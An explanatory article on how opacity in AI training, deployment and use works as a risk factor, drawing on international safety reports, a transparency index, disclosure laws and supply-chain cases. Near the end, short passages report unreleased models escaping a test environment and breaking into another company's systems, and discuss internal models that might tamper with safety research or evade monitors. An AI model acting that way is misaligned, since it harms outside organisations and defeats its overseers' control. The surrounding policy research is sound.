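# Opacity in how general-purpose AI is trained, deployed and used, as a risk factor

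## What did the 2024 report mean by AI being hard to track?

General-purpose AI is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the best-known kind. The same model can draft a letter, write computer code and answer a medical question. The companies that build these models know a good deal about how they were made, but governments, independent researchers and the public know much less. These outsiders also know little about where the models end up and what people do with them. Opacity here means this lack of information.

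In May 2024, 75 experts listed the difficulty of tracking AI among the conditions that make AI more dangerous, in the interim version of an international report on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the report. The plan for it dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* web page, the government commissioned the work, and a panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations oversaw it. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, described the report as a synthesis of existing research and left the policy choices to governments. The experts had about six months to write it. Bengio kept company representatives out of the drafting to avoid conflicts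 of interest, so the report's account of tracking AI comes from outside the companies.

### Who holds which piece of the record

Suppose a company, the developer, trains a language model. It collects a vast amount of text and processes it on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The total amount of calculation is called the training compute. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, which determine how the model answers.

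A second company, a cloud host, runs the model in its data centres. Other firms' software can send the model questions through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another on someone else's computers. A third company, a small firm, builds an app that answers pharmacists' questions about dangerous combinations of drugs. The app adds a screen to type on, a set of standing instructions and a filter for bad answers. This firm is a deployer, a company that puts the model into a product. (A developer can also deploy its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.) The user is a pharmacist who types a question and acts on the answer. Together with the suppliers of chips and data, these organisations make up an AI supply chain.

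The developer knows what text the model was trained on, the host can count requests, the small firm knows its customers and its own instructions, and only the pharmacist knows what happened at the counter. Records of who uses a model, how much and for what are called usage data, and in this case they are held in several places. A health regulator who wants to know how many pharmacies rely on the model has none of these records unless somebody hands them over. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows relevant facts that another lacks.

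Suppose a patient takes a harmful combination of pills. Attribution of harm means establishing which system, and which people or organisations, caused it. Here, investigators would have to start from scattered records. The model may have learned something false, the firm may have written careless instructions, or the pharmacist may have misread the screen.

AI is harder to track when a model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. The small firm can then run a copy on its own computers, and neither the developer nor the host sees any of the requests. Tracking is also hard in internal deployment, when a developer uses a model inside its own organisation, often before any release. Outsiders may not even know that the model exists.

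### A risk factor is not a risk

The interim report defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability or the severity without being a harm itself. The report gives the example of weak guardrails, meaning weak restrictions on what a model will produce, which make it easier to misuse a model for a cyberattack.

Opacity can make a harm worse without causing it. If forty pharmacies get the same wrong answer from an AI system in the same month and nobody compares the complaints, the regulator's ignorance did not cause the error, but it lets the fault last longer and reach more patients. The interim report does not spell out this mechanism, though it is the most natural reading of the claim. Unlike most other risk factors, opacity can also hide the size of the risk it raises. Estimating a risk requires knowing how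 often harms occur and how severe they are, and much of that knowledge has to come from usage data and incident reports.

The writers list seven technical risk factors and, in section 4.4.2, four societal ones:

- Developers compete for market share. A leading model costs a great deal to build and little to distribute, so the company that releases one first may capture most of the market, and it has limited reason to spend time on safety.
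- Regulation moves more slowly than the technology, and a new rule may be out of date by the time it takes effect.
- Lack of transparency makes it hard to determine who is legally liable when AI causes harm.
- The training, deployment and use of general-purpose AI are very difficult to track.

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post on the report's main findings, Bengio took the mixture of technical and societal factors as a sign that AI safety needs many disciplines. However, the report does not give the four societal factors equal standing. Its executive summary mentions competition and slow regulation but omits the two factors that concern missing information.

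### Three sentences on tracking

The paragraph on the fourth factor is only three sentences long. It opens with the claim that the training, deployment and use of general-purpose AI are "very difficult to track". It then gives three reasons for tracking them: to establish liability for harms, to detect and document malicious use, and to notice malfunctions.

These tasks call for different records. In the pharmacy case, a court would want to know exactly which version of the model, with which instructions, produced a particular answer on a particular day. Catching malicious use can require connecting users across services. For example, someone posing as a pharmacist to learn about lethal doses could spread the questions over five apps that all use the same model, and no single firm would see the pattern. For malfunctions, a count of complaints per model, without names, might be enough.

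The paragraph claims that training, deployment and use are all very difficult to track, but its reasons for tracking them concern only use. A reason to track training appears in the pages on copyright, where Bengio et al. say that transparency about training data helps people understand various risks. They add that major developers often do not provide it, possibly in part because they fear lawsuits. The paragraph also doesn't specify how difficult tracking is, or whether it is difficult for regulators, researchers or the developers themselves. Outsiders could already roughly estimate one aspect of training. The interim report includes a chart by Epoch AI, a research organisation, with estimates of the training compute of well-known models. The expected error is a factor of two, or a factor of five for recent undisclosed models such as GPT-4.

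The last sentence compares general-purpose AI with the car, medicine and energy industries, which commonly have comprehensive safety governance. That governance often relies on broadly accepted standards, which general-purpose AI lacks. Other parts of the interim report give an idea of what such governance involves. Nuclear reactor operators have to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Makers of aircraft and medical devices have to produce safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a product stays within set limits of risk. Such industries also commonly use standardised documentation so that people can trace what happened.

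The comparison is somewhat useful because it shows that tracking depends on institutions as well as technology. A pharmacist can read a batch number off a box of pills because rules require it to be printed there. But a general-purpose model can be used in contexts nobody foresaw, whereas a drug has a handful of approved uses, and Bengio et al. concede that practices from these fields are difficult to carry over.

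The report cites three papers on why AI should be tracked: *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung and colleagues (2023), *Visibility into AI Agents* by Chan and colleagues (2024) and *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* by Kolt and colleagues (2024). All three are proposals, arguing that governments and others need more visibility into AI or that developers should report more. They do not measure how much outsiders can see. Markus Anderljung and Noam Kolt co-wrote all three, so the support comes from a fairly small circle of researchers. The claim may well be right, but the May 2024 report did not demonstrate it.

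### Liability and the inside of the model

The tracking factor overlaps with the liability factor, since liability is one of the reasons for tracking. The simplest way to distinguish them is by timing. Tracking is ongoing monitoring that starts before anyone has complained, while a liability case begins after a harm, when there is a victim and a suspect system and the parties want evidence about that case.

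Either can exist without the other. A court could order the small firm to produce its logs in a country where no authority knows how many pharmacies use the app. A complete register of pharmacies and models would still leave open who has to pay when the developer, the firm and the pharmacist each contributed to the error. The 2024 report treats this division of labour as a separate difficulty for liability.

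Interpretability is a different problem. It concerns how a model's internal workings produce its answers, and the interim report lists it under the technical factors. The report compares scientists' understanding of these models to their understanding of brains or cells, as opposed to aeroplanes or power plants. Developers lack this understanding too. A developer can disclose the text it used, the compute it used and the customers it serves, but it has no record explaining why the model gave a particular answer.

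The 2024 report's terminology blurred the difference between opacity inherent in AI systems and secrecy that companies choose. Its glossary entry for "algorithmic transparency" covers both a model's inner workings and the data that went into it. Its paragraph on liability starts with the "inherent" lack of transparency of AI systems, then includes commercially sensitive training data as part of the problem, although companies choose to keep that data secret and could choose to disclose it.

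### From "difficult to track" to "information asymmetries"

The full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, with 96 experts. Its glossary still has an entry for risk factors, but the report now presents the societal ones as four challenges for risk management and policymaking. Tracking is no longer one of the four, and a concern about AI companies that governments cannot let fail has replaced it. The report moved the sentence on tracking into the point about liability. It also distinguishes algorithmic transparency from "institutional transparency", its term for what companies disclose about their data, methods and decisions.

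The 2025 version keeps all the earlier reasons for tracking and the comparison with cars, medicines and energy, but makes two changes that are easy to miss. It refers to "development and use" instead of just "use", which partly corrects the earlier omission of training. It also changes the argument about standards: the 2024 report said that AI governance lacked accepted standards, while the 2025 version says that such standards are hard to develop without transparency. The later claim is stronger because it makes opacity a cause of weak governance.

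In the 2025 edition, opacity also moved up into the executive summary, as an "information gap" between what AI companies know about their systems and what governments and non-industry researchers know. Companies often share little, especially before a wide release, citing both commercial and safety concerns. The term makes clear who finds tracking difficult, but it leaves out cases where the company lacks the knowledge too. Bengio and his co-writers note elsewhere in the report that the developer of an open-weight model may find it difficult or impossible to monitor misuse. They also warn that users might not always know what their own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little oversight, are doing. Disclosure rules can narrow an information gap, but they cannot produce records that nobody keeps.

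The second edition, published in February 2026, has a new scheme of ten challenges in four categories, one of which is "information asymmetries" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This category includes developers usually limiting what they say about training data, but it also covers cost and access. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so independent researchers cannot repeat the work to check it, and leading companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. This widens the idea considerably, because a university could not afford to rerun the training even if the developer published everything.

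The other points in the 2024 paragraph now appear in different places. The difficulty of tracing harm is discussed under market failures, because companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The monitoring of uses is discussed under coordination problems, where Bengio and colleagues write that developers, regulators and policymakers all struggle to follow the full range of applications that one model supports, as in the earlier case where nobody has the whole picture. In the chapter on risk management practices, they also point to fragmented information sharing between developers, deployers and infrastructure providers, much as in the pharmacy example. The comparison with other safety-critical industries is now used to support a point about interpretability, and the reasons for tracking are no longer listed together among the challenges.

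Unlike the 2024 paragraph, the 2026 edition also presents the companies' side. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers can have legitimate reasons not to disclose training data. They may want to protect intellectual property, keep a competitive advantage or make their models more secure. But nondisclosure, they add, can also conceal problematic practices, including the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's reasons are legitimate without seeing at least some of what it withholds. The legitimate reasons are also stronger arguments against publication than against confidential disclosure, because a developer can show a trade secret to a regulator or an auditor without revealing it to competitors, though every extra reader adds some chance of a leak.

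## How much do developers disclose about how their models are trained?

The May 2024 report gave no measurements to support its claim about training. The most detailed measurements come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they make public. ("Foundation model" means roughly the same as general-purpose AI model.) The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with a point for each yes. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour, chips, energy and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture, test results and release. The other 36, called "downstream", cover usage, company policies and monitoring after release.

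The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven agreed. It wrote reports for six more that it considered too important to leave out, searching public documents by hand and with an AI agent. Two people independently scored every answer. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

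| Company | Flagship model in 2025 | Open weights? | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | – | 32 |
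| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | No | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | – | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | – | 14 |

The average score for 2025 was about 41. Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, where they earned 15% of the available points. They earned 25% on usage data, 26% on training compute, 29% on the model's impact and 31% on how they acquired their data. On the upstream indicators, the average was 9 out of 34, or about 7 without IBM, which earned all 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

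### What earns a point

One indicator measures whether a developer discloses which capabilities it was trying to give its model. In 2023 and 2024, a company could earn the point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues decided that phrases as broad as "text generation" were of no use, so a company must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in post-training, the later stage of training in which developers refine a model's behaviour. Seven of the 13 companies did so. The others tended to list things their models do well without making clear whether they had aimed for them.

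Another indicator covers how developers retain and delete users' data. OpenAI earned this point. Anthropic did not, because it left unclear how a user's deletion request affects the training data for current and future models.

A developer can earn a point without disclosing the fact in question if it admits that it lacks the information and names the organisation that has it. Writer earned all five points for usage data and IBM earned four, yet both say they lack key information from deployers about how much customers use their models and for what. No company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic comes closest on usage in general, having published an analysis of a million consumer conversations.

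### The fall from 58 to 41

The average in the 2024 edition was 58. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by four of the index's authors, takes its title from the fall. The two averages are not directly comparable, though, because both the indicators and the set of companies changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same. Fifty-five are new, and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones, in several cases to make them stricter. The newly included companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, average about 22.

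Scores also depend on who writes the report. In 2024 every company wrote its own and could reveal new facts in it. In 2025 the seven reports written by companies averaged 54 points, and the six written by the team averaged 25. Some of that gap probably reflects real secrecy, since the companies that wrote no report also did somewhat worse on six indicators that anyone can check from public material. But the method also contributes, because an outside team can't find unpublished information, such as an organisation chart, that a company could disclose in its own report.

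A fairer comparison uses only the nine companies scored in both years. Their average fell from about 55 to 49, but the later test was harder, so their behaviour may not have changed at all. The drop came entirely from Meta and Mistral. The average for the other seven rose slightly because of gains by IBM and Writer.

Some companies have stopped publishing specific facts they used to disclose, which is better evidence of decline. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how many arithmetic operations it took to train its flagship model (6 × 10²³), how much energy this used and how much carbon it emitted. It gave none of these figures for its 2025 flagship. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had previously given as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta released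 no technical report for Llama 4.

One regression Wan and colleagues list, in Meta's disclosure of its training hardware, is less convincing. Meta used to say that it had trained on 16,000 chips of a certain type. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. Chip-hours are arguably more useful because, unlike a chip count alone, they let an outsider estimate training compute.

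The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe flagship models of May 2025, which the leading developers have since replaced. The scores also leave out models that companies use only internally.

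### Why open weights are not enough

Anyone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 can count its parameters and study its architecture, but the download does not include the text DeepSeek trained it on or any record of who uses it. The scores follow this pattern. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned three of the four points for information about the model itself, while Google and OpenAI earned none. The first three each earned a point for disclosing the size of their training data, but none for its other properties or for usage data. Their average total score is about 30.

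The five open-weight developers score 50 on average, compared with 35 for the other eight companies, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the entire difference. Writer, which did not release its weights, has the second-highest score. Only IBM gives outsiders access to its training data and describes the data well enough for researchers to replicate it.

Wan and colleagues conclude from this spread that disclosure depends largely on what each company chooses to do. That seems right but incomplete. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer almost every question and stay in business, but it is weaker evidence about how much the largest developers could disclose without harming their business. IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, whereas a leading model costs hundreds of millions. IBM also sells to businesses, which have their own reasons to ask what went into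 a product. Developers disclose the least about compute for the models that probably took the most of it.

### Two laws on training data

California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California's law, AB 2013, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics a developer must address, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted material. Developers may give estimates or ranges for some of the numbers. The law has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition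 law.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content, using a six-page template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three sections. The first identifies the developer and the model. The second covers each type of data source: public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from the web, users' data and synthetic data (data generated by AI). The third covers how the developer dealt with legal limits on text and data mining and removed illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, although the EU's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

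Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively for these summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many major developers had released updated models since the template appeared. Enforcement had not yet begun, so companies had a duty to publish summaries but faced no penalty for failing to do so.

OpenAI's statement under California's AB 2013 covers the company's systems together and groups their data into broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also says that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, complains that the statement does not tell copyright holders whether their property is in the data. An illustrator, for example, would learn almost nothing from it about whether OpenAI used a particular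 drawing. But AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" and does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so a vague statement may still be lawful.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this a specification gap, meaning that the required disclosure cannot achieve the stated goal. The illustrator needs what they call membership access, a service that reports whether a given document was in the training data. They also warn that outsiders can hardly check the summaries, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, and questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. The first sign of a false statement may have to come from a data supplier or a worker who knows it is false.

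Orr objects that even a full list of the training data would not show why a developer chose it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run web crawlers, programs that collect pages automatically, but outsiders don't know what determines which pages the crawlers fetch first. Research on crawling suggests that the order can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources from institutions. Someone who thinks a model treats a group unfairly would need to know why the developer chose its data in order to challenge that choice.

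This is a good objection for bias, but it matters less for copyright, where the illustrator mainly wants to know whether the drawing is in the data. Requiring developers to state their reasons may not solve the problem either. Orr points out that existing documentation turns a messy series of decisions into a neat story after the fact, and required statements could easily do the same.

### xAI's challenge

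xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it three days before the law took effect. It argues that the state is compelling it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. It also calls the law too vague. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which the state has more freedom to require, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

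On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in force, and xAI has posted a summary that names broad groups of data. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law during the case, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the ruling could threaten other disclosure laws, including future ones.

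### Reasons for withholding

Companies most readily cite trade secrets as their reason for not disclosing more. Anthropic told the index team that information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. According to Popular AI, xAI argues that competitors could copy its choice of data if it disclosed even some of its sources. This is plausible for a detailed list of sources but much less so for a description like "publicly available internet data". A drawback of California's position is that vaguer summaries are safer for companies but less informative.

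Google also gives security reasons for withholding details. If attackers knew its training data sources, they could plant harmful material in them (data poisoning), and details of compute and architecture might help someone reverse-engineer a model. Wan and colleagues reply that eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, publish the measures they take against theft of their models' weights, at a level of detail that does little or nothing to weaken their protection. This argument supports publishing general descriptions, but a list of exact web addresses could still help an attacker.

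Fear of copyright lawsuits gives developers a third reason, besides concern about rivals and attackers, to withhold details of their training data. Anthropic settled one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Plaintiffs may still obtain the data through the courts. For the public, fear of lawsuits is the weakest of the three reasons for secrecy, because the withheld information may be evidence of wrongdoing.

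Secrecy about data also makes it harder to judge what a model can do. If a test's questions were in the training data, the model's score may overstate its ability. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. AI researchers raised this problem in a brief supporting California, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

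### The case for publishing training compute

Neither California's 12 topics nor the EU's template covers training compute. Ritchie and colleagues at the statistics website Our World in Data argue in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026) that companies could publish it the same day if they wanted to. They already know the figure, because they need it for reports to regulators.

AI improves partly because companies use more compute and partly because researchers find better ways to use it. If compute accounts for most of the progress, the time it takes to build chip factories, data centres and power grids limits how fast AI can advance. If better methods account for most of it, progress could be much faster. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case without knowing how much compute went into each model.

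Epoch AI's estimates of training compute seem to have become less accurate. In the May 2024 report, they had an expected error of no more than a factor of five, while Ritchie says they can be off by as much as a factor of 30. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an expected error and the second is a maximum. But Ritchie also reports that half of the models have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. The claim that AI is very difficult to track is therefore truer of training compute now than it was in 2024.

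Kevin Lacker, a reader of Ritchie's post, objected that companies would count operations differently and that an operation on an old chip is not equivalent to one on a new chip. A shared method would solve much of the first problem, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has one. Google endorses that method but still declines to publish its compute figures, arguing that rivals could combine them with parameter counts and data summaries to work out its approach. This argument is stronger against publishing all three together than against publishing compute alone. Google still has a point, because a compute figure that showed the public how much of a model's progress came from know-how would also show its competitors.

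## Why is it hard to see where models are deployed and what they are used for?

Even if a developer published everything about how it trained a model, outsiders would not know where the model was deployed, and the developer might not know either. A company in an AI supply chain usually knows its own suppliers and customers, and perhaps who they deal with in turn, but little beyond that. Researchers call this limit the "accountability horizon". In the pharmacy example, the developer may know that the small firm is a customer but not that the app's users are pharmacists.

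*Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, the instructions that companies attach to whatever a user types. Several companies in the chain can add instructions, and each sees only its own. Suppose the developer told the model to keep its answers short and another company told it to list every warning. The model might drop a warning, and neither company would find the cause in its own instructions.

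Open weights do not solve this problem, because the software around the model can stay hidden. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, imagine an employee telling a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, an open-weight model writes a reply, and the company ends up with a formal report on the employee. Studying the open-weight model would not reveal why the company has that report.

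*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may not learn about a risk. A company may keep the risk confidential, a company may not realise that it has created the risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' components work together. Contracts could require companies to share what they know, but this would not help when no company knows about the risk.

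### A map made from public documents

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to reconstruct the chain from outside. They started with 36 organisations that provide models, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For each one, a program searched Google for news of deals and partnerships in every month since November 2022. A language model then read the pages and recorded who supplies, funds or works with whom. The map draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 when those that rarely appear are excluded.

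The map can show more than one step in a model's path from developer to user. For example, it records that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. The entries seem fairly accurate. Of the 50 that the team checked by hand, 45 were fully correct, four had sources that the team could no longer check, and one described a completed deal as a proposal.

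The bigger problem is that the map cannot show private deals and relies mainly on English-language pages. About 80% of the relationships in a given month each appear in only one document, so many would be missing if one journalist or press officer had not written about them. Even heavily covered deals can be unclear. Cen and colleagues found 31 documents about Nvidia's investment in OpenAI in February 2026, with reported amounts ranging from about $20 billion to as much as $100 billion.

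Coverage is best for the large model providers and gets worse closer to the users. A small firm that signs up for an API has no reason to issue a press release, and even a recorded deal rarely shows how much the customer uses the model. The map is therefore good evidence about who dominates the industry, but the health regulator could not use it to find out how many pharmacies rely on a model.

### Products that do not name their model

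In March 2026 Cursor, a widely used programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the announcement left out that Cursor had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A developer who goes by Fynn discovered this within hours by sending Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that shows what passes between an app and the internet. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Cursor confirmed the connection the same day, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. A Cursor executive said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) that about a quarter of the compute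 behind the final model came from Kimi and the rest from Cursor's own training.

The discovery took some luck, because the method worked only while somebody had left "kimi" in the name and Cursor was not blocking this kind of interception. Cursor had blocked it for its previous model and soon did so again. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had access through a commercial arrangement with a hosting company, Fireworks AI, so Cursor was not hiding a theft. Customers still did not know what was in the product, although Cursor and Fireworks did.

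By April, two committees of the US House of Representatives had already written to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, with similar questions about their use of Chinese models and their reasons for choosing them (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The committees also examined the delivery company DoorDash, and published their report in November.

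House committees learned that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on servers in the United States. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that one assistant built this way handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. For tracking, the lack of payments and agreements matters more than where the models come from. A company that downloads a model for free may leave no contract or invoice, so the developer may not know about even its direct users. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

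The first finding of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) is that American companies already use these models widely, "but much of that use is hard to track". The committees compare the models with Huawei telecoms equipment, which American networks had to remove at great expense. Technicians can find a radio on a mast, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without mentioning where it came from. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. That count covers only published versions and does not show how much anyone uses them.

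The report has a political purpose, as its Republican chairs want American companies to stop relying on Chinese AI. Its three companies are only examples, so they cannot show how widespread the practice is. But the report supports the claim about tracking, because two congressional committees spent seven months on the question, with document requests and briefings from the companies, and learned in detail about only three firms.

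It is less clear how much a hidden base model matters after heavy retraining. The committees write that a renamed model still carries the original's training and behaviour. But Cursor used three times as much compute on its own training for Composer 2 as went into the base model, Kimi, so finding out how much of Kimi's behaviour remains would require testing. Customers who don't know about Kimi can't ask for that test.

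### Hosts that serve altered versions

Knowing a model's correct name may not be enough to tell which model is answering. A host that runs an open-weight model can store the model's parameters less precisely to save memory (quantisation), or it can set the model up badly. Moonshot AI released a set of tests called *K2 Vendor Verifier* after noticing "significant differences" between hosts of its Kimi K2 model. The tests check tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software, for example to run a search. If the format is wrong, the software cannot carry out the request.

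In one run of these tests, the model made 1,286 tool calls on Moonshot's own service, all in the correct format. An engineer then tried to reproduce this with vLLM, a popular free program for running models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes the engineer's first result as "broken", although nobody had set out to change the model.

Moonshot has since expanded the tests into the Kimi Vendor Verifier. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the verifier also checks how a host's version handles images, long answers and programming tasks, and Moonshot plans a public leaderboard of hosts. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it is grading its competitors. The tests measure accuracy, so a host could pass them all while using different safety filters or adding its own instructions. A regulator who counted complaints by model name would mix up faults in the model with faults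 in the hosting.

### Models at work inside the developer

The public sometimes learns about a developer's internal models through an accident. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident appears in 35 of the documents that Cen and colleagues collected. OpenAI was testing the models rather than using them for everyday work, but the case shows that a model can affect other organisations before its release.

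Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, are most concerned about models that help to build other models, because such a model could tamper with safety research or its successor's training data. They define internal deployment by the work a model does, such as writing training code or running evaluations, while other researchers count a deployment as internal only if nobody outside the company has access to the model. Defining it by the work seems better, because a model can do sensitive work inside a company while the public uses it too.

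They want developers to answer questions on four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** How do the internal models relate to the public ones, how do they score on tests of AI research, and what share of internal computing do they use?
- **Usage:** What tasks do they perform, do they work without human direction for minutes or for days, and what proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
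- **Safety measures:** How does the company monitor the models, and has it tried to get them to fool the monitors?
- **Governance:** Which uses does the company forbid, and roughly how many employees have access?

Some existing rules address developers' internal use of their models. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state a summary every quarter. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for a description of how a model has been used, including in the development of other models. But neither text specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose or make public, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so two developers could both comply and still tell a regulator very different things.

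As with training data, developers can object that disclosure would help rivals and attackers. Details of safeguards could also help a misaligned model get around them, and news that one company had moved much of its computing to internal research might push rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted auditors. They concede that a regulator may still object to what it reads, but disclosure is partly meant to let regulators raise such objections.

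Some developers volunteer information. Anthropic said that its staff widely used its Mythos model internally late in its development, and that an early version made them about four times as productive on average. Such statements are useful, but outsiders have to take them on trust. Access to the company's systems can reveal more. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

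### Who has the usage records

Whoever runs a model can see what users ask it and what it answers. Developers share little of this information, as their low scores for usage data in the transparency index show. Anthropic's analysis of a million consumer conversations gives some idea of how people use a chatbot. It does not cover companies that build Anthropic's models into their own products, or users of other developers' models, who may want different things.

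Developers also publish threat reports describing misuse they have detected. These reports can show that a certain kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is, because the company chooses which cases to publish and a longer list may reflect either more misuse or better detection. Even a developer that can see the requests may not know who sent them. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China cite federal investigations that found Chinese developers using fake accounts and proxy networks to copy the abilities of American models.

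In some cases nobody keeps a record of how a model is used, and customers want it that way. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) noted that some cloud providers promised business customers not to log their requests. Google's version of this promise allowed it to keep logs for 72 hours. If a pharmacist complained about a wrong answer a week after receiving it, the log would no longer exist to be checked.

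A model that runs on the user's own computer may leave no record with any company. The House committees mention press reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026 using a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have warned the banks through a threat report.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used, and they examine three ways to increase it. The May 2024 report cited their paper in its discussion of tracking.

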